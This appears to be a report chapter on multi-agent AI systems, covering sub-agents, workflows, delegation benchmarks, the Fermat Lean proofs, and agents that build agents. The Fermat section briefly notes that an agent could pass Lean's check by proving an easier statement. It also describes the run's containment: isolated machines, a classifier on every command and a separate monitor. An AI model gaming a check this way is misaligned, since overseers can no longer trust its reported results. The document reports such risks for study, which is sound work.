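In the contracts example, the lead agent kept the plan in its context window and decided what to do next after each result. Claude Code also offers agent teams, whose longer-lasting members can message one another, and dynamic workflows, in which the model writes a short program that starts the sub-agents. The table is based on Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*.

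| | Temporary sub-agents | Agent team | Workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines the next step | The lead agent, turn by turn | The lead agent, turn by turn | The program |
| Where results go | The lead agent's context window | A shared task list | The program's variables |
| Usual size | A few at a time | A handful | Dozens to hundreds |
| What people can reuse | Each sub-agent's definition | The team's definition | The whole procedure |

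A team suits work in which one member's discovery changes what another should do. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes a large example in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The agents worked on the same code without active human intervention. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 in model charges, they had a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux, a widely used operating system.

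Shared files often cause trouble for teams, because two agents that edit the same file can overwrite each other's changes. Claude Code can give each sub-agent its own copy of the code, but it doesn't do this for team members, so Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* advises assigning each member a different set of files.

Workflows are the newest of the three, released by Anthropic in late May 2026. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes them as a way for Claude to write its own harness to fit the job. A workflow for the contracts would begin with one agent that lists the files. The program would then start one sub-agent per file, each with the same instruction and a form to fill in. If an answer doesn't fit the form, the sub-agent has to try again, up to five attempts. The program could start a second agent to check each answer for errors, and a last agent to rank the contracts.

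The checking step is part of the program, so it runs for every contract. A lead agent working turn by turn might check the first few and skip the rest. *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* (Tuggle and Chan, 2026) gives this as a reason to use a workflow to fact-check a draft investor update. The workflow runs verifiers and sceptics in parallel to check the draft against its source documents.

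A program follows its plan even when the plan turns out to be wrong. The lead agent in the example could look up inflation as soon as it learned about clause 12, but a workflow would do so only if its program already allowed for that case. The manager also can't give new instructions while the workflow is running. Anthropic suggests running each stage as a separate workflow if a person needs to approve the results in between.

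When a sub-agent fails permanently inside one of these parallel steps, the program receives an empty result and continues. Anthropic's sample program, which audits code files, drops the empty results. A contracts workflow copied from it could rank nine of ten contracts without reporting that one is missing, so its program should compare the number of answers with the number of files.

By default, Anthropic lets a workflow run no more than 16 sub-agents at once, and a single workflow can start at most 1,000. Claude Code shows a warning when a workflow schedules more than 25 sub-agents or is projected to use more than 1.5 million tokens, but the warning doesn't stop the run. Anthropic recommends trying a small part of the job first, which for the manager might mean two contracts.

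### Training a lead agent

Models can get better at deciding how to split a job. Ruan and colleagues replaced AOrchestra's lead agent with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, and kept Gemini 3 Flash for the sub-agents. The score on GAIA fell from 80% to 57%. They then trained the small model to imitate 2,000 records of Gemini 3 Flash leading such jobs, and the score rose to 68%. The trained model made 56% more delegation attempts, so part of what it learned was probably to keep trying. The cost per question almost doubled, from $0.36 to $0.68.

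They also improved a lead agent without training it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read records of completed jobs, including their costs, and rewrote the lead agent's instructions over five rounds. Accuracy on GAIA rose from 72% to 75%, or five more correct answers, while the cost per question fell from $0.70 to $0.57. The lead agent could choose among several models for its sub-agents, so it could save money by giving easy work to cheaper ones.

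Reinforcement learning can, at least in principle, teach a lead agent to plan better than a model it imitates, which imitation alone can't do, because the agent tries different plans and learns from how they turn out. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning in *E³-ORCH*. They name Claude Code's agent teams and Kimi K2.5 Agent Swarm, from the Chinese company Moonshot, among the advanced systems that coordinate agents as work proceeds, but argue that most coordination methods still depend on hand-written rules and prompts.

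Their lead agent works in rounds. It sets a milestone, which is a goal it can check, and divides the work into subtasks. Its plan assigns each subtask to an agent and lists any other subtasks whose results that agent needs. Subtasks that aren't waiting for others run in parallel. The lead agent then looks at the combined results and either sets another milestone or gives its answer. In the contracts job, the first milestone might be to extract the terms of all ten contracts, and the second to work out what the increases would cost. The lead agent would plan the inflation search only after finding that it was needed.

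When training such an agent, it is hard to tell which decisions deserve credit, because a correct final ranking may come from a good plan or from a capable sub-agent that made up for a bad one. Liu and colleagues handle this by branching, in which they keep everything in a job up to a certain decision, replace that decision with an alternative and run the job to the end again. Because the branches share the same history, differences between their results are better evidence of the decision's effect. Training changes only the lead agent's model, not the sub-agents' models.

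Each decision earns three rewards. The cost reward is positive if the decision leads to less spending than its alternatives did on average. The completeness reward is 1 if the plan is well formed and runs, and 0 if it isn't, for example because two subtasks are each waiting for the other. The performance reward depends on how many of the runs that followed the decision reached the right answer. With *k* successes in *n* runs, it is

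*R* = 1 − B(*k* + 1, 2*n* − *k* + 2) / B(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1)

where B is the beta function, a standard function in probability. *R* is the estimated probability that the decision has a higher true success rate than one that failed in all *n* runs. One success in one run gives 0.83, while three successes in four runs give 0.98, although the raw success rate is lower. The formula therefore gives less credit to a decision that may just have been lucky.

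E³-Orch beat the strongest rival methods by 0.7 to 3.8 points on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, research and tasks in simulated physical settings. It also scored 1.16 to 1.59 times higher on a measure of efficiency that accounts for cost. The lead agent could use sub-agents that were not part of its training, which matters for a company that changes models often.

The gains in accuracy are modest. The method also needs tasks with known answers, because the performance reward depends on marking each result right or wrong. A purchasing department could supply answers for last year's contracts if a lawyer had checked them, but would find it much harder to mark a plan for reorganising the department.

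### Two computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem shows the same steps on a far larger scale. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step, including the many that mathematicians leave out because they seem obvious. Mathematicians had expected formalising Fermat's Last Theorem to take years.

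Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the first successful run began on 7 August 2026 and took dozens of agents 11 days. The agents produced about six billion output tokens and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. They proved 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof.

Earlier attempts had failed. According to Anthropic, the agents made some progress but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, moved it to Prove2Me, a platform he had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia, describes the platform's main idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs.

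Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones and add them to the tree. Other agents could then look up which unproved statements were ready to work on. Prove2Me kept each statement separate from its proof, so many agents could work without editing the same files. It also stored a plain-language description of each theorem, so agents could find and reuse a result instead of proving it again. The project's plan was stored outside any agent's context window, so an agent that lost its place could find it again.

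Peng occasionally told the agents what to do next, for example "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon." Once the agents finished the proof, Lean checked it, and a separate program confirmed that they had proved the right theorem. The second check matters because an agent could pass Lean's check by proving a slightly different, easier statement.

For the later run, which Martin calls a "toy experiment", Anthropic removed both Prove2Me and the researcher's guidance. It used 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. Their instructions contained 60 statements to prove, the theorem itself and 59 intermediate milestones. The lead agent was told to split up the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were told to expect work from it and ask if a task was unclear. The agents worked out the rest of the organisation themselves. The harness sent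 the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to continue.

The agents shared their work through two ordinary tools, a database and a code repository. They used the database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record what they had finished. Databases of this kind can handle many users writing at once, so two agents were less likely to claim the same task. The repository was managed with Git, a program that tracks changes to files. Each agent worked on its own copy and submitted finished proofs to the main version, where a grader checked them.

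Computing resources were also a limit. Anthropic had earlier tried to run about 100 agents on one shared machine, but more than half of the runs ran out of memory, disk space or processing power, and staff had to stop or restart them. In the 1,000-agent run, each agent had its own small virtual machine.

These machines were also part of the safety precautions, and none had internet access. Each agent could reach the outside only through a gateway, which carried requests to the model, the database and the repository. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor later reviewed all the agents' actions. Anthropic used several safeguards because it considers no single one enough to contain a team of agents.

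The team finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times faster than the August run, and used one-third as many output tokens. Its proof was a little under two million lines, one-seventh as long as the proof from August.

This can't be credited entirely to the larger number of agents, because Anthropic also used a newer model and gave the team the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas, smaller theorems that the August run had already proved. Running the same model with the same lemmas but only 100 agents would better show how much the other 900 contributed.

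The job was also unusually easy to delegate. Lean could check every proof, so the lead agent didn't have to judge whether a helper's work was right. The 59 milestones roughly divided the problem in advance, which a lead agent normally has to do itself. A proved statement also stays proved, so other helpers could safely rely on it. In a purchasing department, by contrast, no program can certify that an agent has read a contract clause correctly, and the supplier may later amend the contract.

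Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at $40 per million output tokens and $8 per million input tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). At that price, the August run's six billion output tokens would cost $240,000. One-third as many tokens, or two billion, would cost about $80,000, which is $80 per agent. Neither figure includes virtual machines or input tokens. Agents that keep rereading files and notes can use many input tokens, and each billion would add $8,000 at the standard price.

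## When does a team of agents beat a single agent, and at what cost?

The time a team of agents saves depends mainly on how much of the job its members can do at the same time, and the team's cost depends on how much they read and write in total.

### Rules for time and cost

If a lead agent divides a job once, the critical path is the lead agent's planning time, plus the slowest sub-agent's time, plus the time the lead agent spends merging the results. The cost covers everything that all the agents read and write.

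Suppose an agent takes six minutes to read each of the purchasing manager's ten contracts. The lead agent plans for four minutes and takes eight to merge and check the answers. The team finishes in 4 + 6 + 8 = 18 minutes, while one agent reading the contracts in turn needs about an hour. But the team's agents work for a total of 72 minutes, 60 for the sub-agents and 12 for the lead agent. If every minute of an agent's work costs the same, the manager pays 20% more to get the ranking 42 minutes sooner.

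The lead agent's 12 minutes would make a team slower than a single agent on small jobs. With two contracts, the team would take 18 minutes and a single agent 12. They would take equally long with three contracts, and the team would be faster with four or more.

Many jobs need several rounds of delegation, for example when one group of sub-agents gathers material and another writes it up. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MS-Eval*, a test of delegation in office work, apply the time rule to each stage of a job and add up the results. They count steps instead of minutes, where a step is a round of tool use or a written reply:

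critical steps = Σₜ (*M*ₜ + maxᵢ *S*ₜ,ᵢ)

*M*ₜ is the number of steps the lead agent takes in stage *t*, and *S*ₜ,ᵢ is the number sub-agent *i* takes in that stage. Among the sub-agents in each stage, only the slowest one's steps count. If the lead agent starts its sub-agents one after another, each runs in its own stage, so all their steps count.

Token use is harder to predict, because a model rereads its whole context window at every step. Suppose a single agent works through ten contracts of 20,000 tokens each, one per step. It reads 20,000 tokens at the first step, 40,000 at the second and 200,000 at the tenth, or 1.1 million in total. Ten sub-agents with one contract each would read 200,000 tokens of contracts between them.

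Discounts on repeated input shrink this difference. In the price lists that Ding and colleagues used, OpenAI and Anthropic charge a tenth of the normal input price for text that a model has recently processed. The single agent's reading would then cost as much as 290,000 new tokens. If each of the ten sub-agents read another 9,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and search results, the team would lose its advantage. The tokens that agents write cost five times as much as new input, so the total cost rises quickly when sub-agents each reason at length about the same question.

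*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a good division of work never increases the amount of text the agents have to read, provided that the job has two parts joined by a single link and the lead agent knows in advance where that link is. The proof ignores the extra instructions and repeated work that delegation brings, and most of the team methods tested in the paper used more tokens than a single agent.

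### Why coding teams often take longer

The time rule assumes that sub-agents run at the same time, which they often don't. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Codex, Claude Code and Moonshot's Kimi Code on 354 programming tasks. Each agent tried every task once with sub-agents available and once without. Access to sub-agents multiplied average token use by 1.41 to 3.31, depending on the agent.

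Sub-agents also made the average task slower in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark. The exception was Kimi Code's attempts to rebuild whole programs, where the averages with and without sub-agents differed by about 12 seconds and both were close to the 40-minute limit. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, Claude Code took 17.5 minutes per task without sub-agents and 27.8 with them, and the share of bugs it fixed fell from 83% to 59%.

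This is partly because the sub-agents spent little time working in parallel. In the median run, two or more were active at once for 24% of the time with Codex, 53% with Claude Code and 16% with Kimi Code. In about a quarter of its runs, Codex created sub-agents but never had two running at once.

In one attempt, Kimi Code divided the work sensibly but still failed. It had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a program for processing genetic sequences. The lead agent spent the first 17.5 minutes on code that all the program's commands would share, then gave 22 commands to 20 sub-agents. It assumed they could have two hours, and it waited for the whole batch. Only two had reported when time ran out, so the lead agent never combined or tested the pieces, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests. Spreading work over too many sub-agents for the available budget was the most common of the 28 failure patterns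 that Li and colleagues identified.

Teams did better on longer tasks. On LoopsBench, where each task is a long sequence of connected software development work, Claude Code completed six of 28 tasks with sub-agents and two without. Codex completed seven with sub-agents and six without, and Kimi Code completed seven in both cases. Across the four benchmarks of long tasks, teams did better relative to single agents as the programs got larger. The share of tests they passed was on average 8.3 percentage points lower than single agents' on the benchmark with the smallest programs, and 4.3 points higher on LoopsBench.

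When an agent solved a task both alone and with a team, the team was faster in 28% of cases and saved at least a fifth of the time in 13%. The experiment let each lead agent decide how to delegate, so it measured how well products delegated in mid-2026, not how fast a team could be with the best possible plan.

### Which tasks gain

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and MIT, compared single agents with teams on a wider range of work. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement of agents, with equal computing budgets for teams and single agents so that a team couldn't win just by doing more work.

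The table compares two of their arrangements with a single agent. In one, a lead agent assigned the work and checked the results. In the other, agents worked independently and the system simply joined their answers. The changes are relative, so the 81% gain in finance means success rose from 35% to 63%.

| Type of task | Single agent's success | Team with a lead agent | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
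| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | 0% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −1% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −3% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −70% |

Teams whose members debated as equals did 9% better than a single agent on web research and 6% better on office tasks. Across all the tasks and four kinds of team, the average effect of using a team was almost exactly zero.

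The finance questions suited a team because one agent could search regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third searched for information about operations. In Minecraft, a game in which players build things from blocks, each action depends on the one before. A single agent made a wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks and crafting the wall. The team assigned the recipe to one agent and an inventory check to another, although every agent could already see the inventory. The agents used up their budget on messages about the job.

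Even where teams succeeded about as often as a single agent, they were less efficient. They took 58% to 515% more turns, and teams with a lead agent achieved about a third as many successes per token. A much higher early figure, often quoted, comes from Anthropic, which reported in 2025 that its research system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. In that system, a lead agent sent sub-agents to search the web. Because the baseline was a chat, the figure is of little use for comparing a team with a single agent.

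Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent that already succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, because there was less room for improvement and the extra work still used up the budget. Later coding results mostly fit this pattern. Teams gained on LoopsBench, where single agents completed 7% to 25% of tasks, and gained nothing on SWE-bench Verified, where they fixed 71% to 83%. But the 45% cut-off is not reliable, since on RepoZero, a set of code translation tasks, Claude Code started below it and still fell from 43% to 27% when it could use sub-agents.

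The dependencies between a job's steps may be a better guide. Yuan and colleagues draw a job as a network in which an arrow joins two steps if the second needs the first. An arrow is a "bridge" if removing it would split the network in two. In the contracts job, the arrow from each contract's results to the final ranking is a bridge, so a sub-agent can read the contract and pass on one short report. A program has fewer bridges, because a change in one file may affect many others.

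Their results follow this pattern. On Terminal-Bench, whose command-line tasks have few bridges, a single agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 77% of tasks, while three existing team methods solved 67% to 71%. On a set of everyday assistant tasks, the single agent scored 54, the existing team methods scored 53 to 66, and the researchers' own method, which starts a sub-agent only where it predicts a bridge, scored 72. Results with a second model were similar.

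Delegation can also help one model and hurt another on the same job. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) asks agents to build a server that runs a language model, and scores the server by the income it would earn per hour of graphics processor time. When the agents were required to use sub-agents, the score of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 rose from $7.31 to $10.32, while that of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol fell from $9.70 to $2.09. For both models, the runs with sub-agents cost 1.6 to 1.8 times as much as working alone.

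Working alone, GPT-6.1 Sol got its higher score by rebuilding the server's engine. As a lead agent, it kept the slower original design and assigned small changes to sub-agents that had no access to the graphics processors. The comparison rests on single runs, but it shows how dividing a job early can lock in a poor design.

### Office work and the decision to delegate

MS-Eval tests whether a lead agent knows when to use sub-agents. Ding and colleagues assembled 166 tasks from eight settings, including course administration, online retail and academic research. For each task they wrote down the division of work they considered best. They judged that 89 tasks needed delegation and that one agent could handle the other 77 efficiently.

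The plan for a survey of research papers uses nine sub-agents in three waves. Two explore the sources, then five read one paper each, and finally two produce the spreadsheet and the slides. Across the benchmark, tasks that needed sub-agents only to gather information required 8.6 on average, while tasks that needed them only to edit files required 2.3, since fewer agents can usefully edit at the same time.

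Ding and colleagues ran eight models, each once as a single agent and once as a lead agent that could delegate to specialised sub-agents, such as a financial analyst or a writer of office documents. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 are closed models, available only through their makers' services or partners. The other six are open-weight models, which anyone can download. The over-delegation rate is the share of the 77 simple tasks on which a lead agent used sub-agents, and the under-delegation rate is the share of the 89 tasks suited to delegation on which it used none.

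| Model | Over-delegation | Under-delegation | Change in success, points | Cost ratio | Step ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.5% | 7.8% | −21.7 | 2.65 | 1.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.8% | 39.3% | −4.2 | 1.93 | 1.14 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 59.7% | 15.7% | +10.2 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.8% | 50.5% | +10.2 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 64.9% | 8.9% | +4.2 | 1.47 | 0.90 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 9.0% | 79.7% | +3.6 | 1.66 | 1.34 |
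| GLM-5.3-Flash | 50.6% | 26.9% | +1.2 | 2.13 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.1% | 16.8% | 0.0 | 2.02 | 1.08 |

The change in success covers all 166 tasks. The two ratios, calculated from the paper's indices, compare delegation with working alone. They include only successful runs on tasks where the lead agent used sub-agents. A step ratio below 1 means delegation shortened the critical path.

Over the whole benchmark, delegation lowered the cost per task by $0.40 for Kimi K3 and raised it for every other model, by as much as $4.20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With delegation, five of the six open-weight models solved more tasks, and both closed models solved fewer.

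Only three of the changes in success are large enough to be convincing. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 45 tasks that it had solved alone and gained nine that it had failed. Qwen3.8-Max gained 20 tasks and lost three, and Kimi K3 gained 26 and lost nine. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 15 and lost 22, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The contrast between open and closed models may also come from the test conditions. Kimi K3 and both GLM models ran at their maximum reasoning effort, while GPT-5.6 Sol ran at medium. All eight models used a version of Kimi Code, the harness from Kimi K3's maker. Li and colleagues instead paired each model with its native harness because training can adapt a model to particular tools, so GPT-5.6 Sol might delegate better in Codex, its native harness.

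Two attempts at the same task show how much the lead agent's plan matters. The task was to collect data on course enrolment, then produce a spreadsheet, a slide deck and a shared Google Sheet. GLM-5.3 had sub-agents read the course data in parallel and others make the three files in parallel. It needed 23 critical steps, compared with 36 when it worked alone. GPT-5.6 Sol started four sub-agents one after another and needed 63 steps, compared with 25 when it worked alone.

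To examine why results changed, Ding and colleagues compared the two runs for every model and task. The delegation setting helped in 625 cases and hurt in 703, but the lead agent never started a sub-agent in 305 of the helpful cases and 254 of the harmful ones. In those helpful cases, the model found a better solution by itself, perhaps because its instructions were different or because its results vary between runs. Of Kimi K3's 130 helpful cases, 89 involved no delegation, so sub-agents were not the main reason for the best overall result in the table.

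When sub-agents helped, it was usually by keeping bulky material out of the lead agent's context window or by working in parallel. Keeping material out of the context window made 148 successful runs cheaper or shorter. Parallel work did the same for 88 runs and turned another 41 failures into successes. On one task, Kimi K3 hit the 100-step limit when it worked alone, but finished in 67 steps when it divided the pages of a course catalogue among sub-agents.

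Unnecessary delegation made 124 successful runs more expensive. For a literature review, DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly used five sub-agents to research five topics at once, but then started a sixth to write the report, which the lead agent could have done itself. The sixth took 70 steps, and the whole job took 97, compared with 51 for a single agent.

Better judgement about when to delegate doesn't remove the cost. In a separate test, the researchers told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to follow a plan they had written for each task. Over-delegation fell to 1.3% and under-delegation to 2.2%. It took about 13% fewer critical steps than a single agent, but success hardly changed and the cost was about 3.2 times as high. The researchers had written the plans to maximise parallel work and protect the lead agent's context window, not to save money.

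A model can delegate often without benefiting from it. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting work, Claude Fable 5 ran in a harness that let it start sub-agents, and it did so in 89% of its runs, with almost five per task. Its score differed by less than a percentage point from its score in a simpler harness. *APEX-Accounting* attributes heavy delegation to the models' preferences, not to any gain in performance.

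### Teams of equals

Sub-agents in MS-Eval report only to a lead agent. In August 2026, Anthropic described two experiments with larger groups whose members could also talk to one another.

In the first, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Each agent had its own virtual machine, but all of them had the same instructions and shared an online forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. Anthropic compared this with its standard method, in which agents work independently on parts of the code it assigns them.

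With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The team found about three times as many flaws per token.

Most of that advantage came from where the agents looked. About half of the flaws the team found were outside the core code, the only part Anthropic let the independent agents search. Within the core code, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. The experiment therefore shows the value of letting agents choose where to search, but not that talking to one another made them better at searching the same code. A fairer comparison would have given the independent agents the same freedom.

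The methods still complemented each other, with only 12 flaws in common. Members of the team built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, as a coordinated team using Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

A missed flaw in one project doesn't spoil the search in another. In the second experiment, the agents' work was much more closely connected. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy browser game. The agents proposed changes to a shared codebase, and a change entered the game only when an agent merged it.

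The share of proposed changes that agents merged fell as teams grew, most steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In teams of 80, Sonnet agents proposed 876 changes and Opus agents proposed 980, but they completed few of them and abandoned many that conflicted with others.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their work. Telling the agents which kinds of team to form, or appointing one agent as chief executive, made little difference.

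All the games were bad. They ran too fast for people to follow, and the controls were confusing. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste in game design, which more agents couldn't make up for. A high rate of merged changes therefore measures coordination rather than useful output.

### How many agents, and which models?

The best size for a team depends on how many separate parts the job has. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on everyday tasks, their method scored 62 with a limit of two agents, 72 with four and 64 with six. The average task had just under three bridges, so it divided naturally into three or four parts. Raising the limit from two agents to six more than doubled token use. Letting sub-agents start their own sub-agents lowered the scores.

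Other studies found different numbers. Kim and colleagues found that a team using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents that build applications, agents used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight. Total token use kept rising as the team grew, so smaller teams still cost less. Anthropic's 1,000-agent Fermat run shows that far larger teams can work when a job has thousands of parts that a computer can check.

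The lead agent's ability to reason may matter more than the size of its sub-agents' models. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3 models of different sizes, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). A lead agent with 8 billion parameters had three sub-agents, which searched the web, ran code and read files.

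The team answered 12.7% of GAIA's research questions correctly when no agent reasoned at length before acting, 15.8% when the sub-agents did, and 23.0% when only the lead agent did. With the lead agent reasoning, the team scored 23.0% with sub-agents of either 1.7 billion or 8 billion parameters, and 23.6% with sub-agents of 32 billion.

The 8-billion-parameter team also matched a single agent four times its size on GAIA. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the team scored 55% and the larger model 45%, but the team was slightly behind on several other benchmarks. Reasoning by the lead agent added only 0.6 seconds per question because the agent then made fewer tool calls, while reasoning by the sub-agents added 6.1 seconds.

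Kim and colleagues found almost the opposite in a web research test. Strong sub-agents under a weak lead agent did better than weak sub-agents under a strong one, whether the models came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The results probably differ because the sub-agents had different tasks. Żywot and colleagues gave theirs narrow jobs, such as a single search, whereas researching a question across many websites requires judgement at every step. The models in both studies are far weaker than current ones.

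A team of agents usually costs more than a single agent, but it can cost less if the sub-agents' work is simple enough for a cheap model. In *Delegent* (2026), a leading model handed work to Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller one. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the leading model's cost fell from $2.11 to $0.70 per task, and the small model added about 10 cents. Delegation therefore cut the total cost by 62%, and the pair solved at least as many tasks as the leading model alone. On 694 search questions, delegation cut the cost by 59%, and the leading model gave 663 correct answers with or without it.

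The delegation that produced these savings in *Delegent* also slowed the work. The length of the delay depended mainly on the hardware running the small model. It might be acceptable to a company that processes contracts overnight but unacceptable to a manager waiting for an answer.

### When delegation pays

A team does better than a single agent only when the job is long enough for the benefits of dividing it to outweigh the information lost in handoffs. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models this trade-off mathematically. An agent makes more mistakes as its context window fills, but each transfer to a fresh agent also risks introducing errors. If the harm from a filling context eventually exceeds the harm from one transfer, a team does better beyond a certain job length; otherwise, a single agent is better at every length. The paper also cites an argument by Tran and Kiela that one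 agent uses information more efficiently for the same number of reasoning tokens, because a summary can't contain more information than the original.

The purchasing manager's forty contracts probably exceed that length, because a single agent would have to compress its early notes before it reached the end. Ten contracts might fit comfortably in one context window, so a team would mainly save the manager 42 minutes. That is worth paying for if the supplier is on the phone, but not if the manager will read the ranking tomorrow.

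Delegation is a poor choice if each contract's interpretation depends on the one before, if the sub-agents would have to edit the same document, or if merging their answers takes almost as long as producing them. If the sub-agents took six minutes but a person then spent an hour reconciling their reports, the team would be slower than a single agent that returned one consistent ranking.

To choose between a team and a single agent, a company has to compare their costs as well as their performance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends running the existing single agent and the proposed team on the same tasks, with the same tests of success and a limit on cost. The cost has to include every agent's work, and the company should measure elapsed time separately. It should also check the logs to confirm that the lead agent started sub-agents. The manager could run this comparison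 on last year's contracts.

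## Are agents already building and installing other agents inside companies?

Agents already help people build other agents, and at least one company sells an agent that builds them on request. It is much harder to find published cases in which an agent decided by itself that an organisation needed a new digital worker. Meanwhile, AI companies are hiring more and more engineers to install their systems at customers' offices.

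### Agents that help staff build agents

Rakuten reports one of the fastest rollouts. According to Anthropic, it put agents to work in product, sales, marketing and finance within a week of getting access to Claude Managed Agents, a service for building and running agents. Rakuten connected the agents to its own task system and to Slack and Microsoft Teams, where staff exchange messages.

Yusuke Kaji, who runs AI for business at Rakuten, used to need people who could code to build an agent, but now his team needs people who understand the business problem. In a purchasing department, that might be a buyer who has never programmed but knows which suppliers accept late notice.

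Rakuten says its agents close issues about ten times faster. But the company keeps taking on more tasks, and people have to judge the results, so human judgement is now the constraint. Suppose a department's managers can properly assess 30 finished tasks a day. If its agents go from finishing 10 tasks a day to 100, the department can use only 30 of them, so its output triples instead of growing tenfold.

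Anthropic published this account to promote Claude. It doesn't define an "issue" or give an earlier setup time to compare with the week. Rakuten had also been using Claude since March 2025, so its lawyers and security staff had probably approved the supplier long before that week. A new customer would still have to complete those reviews. Anthropic also doesn't report how much of the building Claude did and how much Kaji's team did.

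Other tools guide staff through setting up an agent one choice at a time. The software company Salesforce teaches customers to set up its service agents in *Configure Agentforce for Service*, an exercise about a fictional holiday resort. Learners create an agent through a guided setup, assign the topics it may discuss and the actions it may take, and build custom actions from "flows", which are automated sequences of steps. Guided setup reduces the need for programming, but somebody still has to know what the resort's guests ask for and which system holds the bookings.

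### Agents that build agents on request

Sierra, which sells customer-service agents to large companies, has handed much of the work of building them to an agent called Ghostwriter. A customer describes the agent it wants in plain English, or uploads written procedures, call transcripts or photos of a whiteboard. Ghostwriter identifies what the new agent must do, including in unusual cases, and builds it for voice, chat and email, according to Sierra's *Agents as a Service*. It can test the new agent in a sandbox, a separate copy of the system where mistakes do no harm. After launch, Ghostwriter looks for problems in real conversations and prepares improvements for people to review.

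Sierra had to rebuild its own platform so that an agent could work on it directly, without menus and forms. Many companies have older systems that don't allow this. Even if Ghostwriter wrote a good refund agent for one of these companies, an engineer would still have to connect the agent to the payment records.

Ghostwriter launched on 25 March 2026, according to My AskAI's *Sierra AI* (2026). That review, published by a competitor two days after the launch, noted that there was no feedback from real use yet. Most of the later evidence comes from Sierra. In Sierra's *How customer teams became software builders*, an executive at the retailer Minted says that improvements to its agent once took days or weeks of coordination between teams and now happen in real time. Minted saved this time on changing an agent it already had, not on installing one.

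Sierra also invited 30 people from 17 companies to build agents at an event. Everyone left with a working agent, whatever their technical background, according to Sierra's *Takeaways from our Ghostwriter hackathon*. One group used 10,000 call transcripts to build a voice agent for pharmacy benefits. Another built an agent that reads a customer's existing documentation to replace a technical setup that takes 20 to 40 minutes. Such baseline figures are rare, but Sierra doesn't say how long setup takes with the agent. Working at an event also doesn't show that an agent can pass a security review or handle an angry caller.

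Sierra's *Fast to build faster to impact* describes a complete rollout in which a customer had an agent running in two countries within six weeks. The tools it names are Agent Studio, which requires no code, and a kit for programmers. Timing a similar customer's rollout with Ghostwriter would help show how much of the six weeks went to building the agent and how much to everything else.

### Agents that decide a new agent is needed

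Lead agents already start temporary sub-agents on their own, and some do it far too often. Adding a permanent digital worker is a bigger commitment.

Anthropic's internal teams come closest to letting agents make this decision. When a project begins, staff discuss with the agents which roles to fill. Anthropic says an agent may then start others so that each task goes to one with the right memory and access. But people add the new roles. One engineering team added a release-manager agent when its releases became more complicated. The team also keeps a file describing each agent's role, which lets colleagues quickly set up more agents of the same type.

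Some of Anthropic's agents can propose new projects, but people choose which agents can do this and set the goal the projects must serve. One agent suggested clearer error messages for new users, and more of those users completed the setup the following week. An agent could presumably also propose a new digital worker. For example, an agent that maintains the purchasing department's contract register might notice that finance asks for the same forecast every Monday and suggest a permanent forecasting agent.

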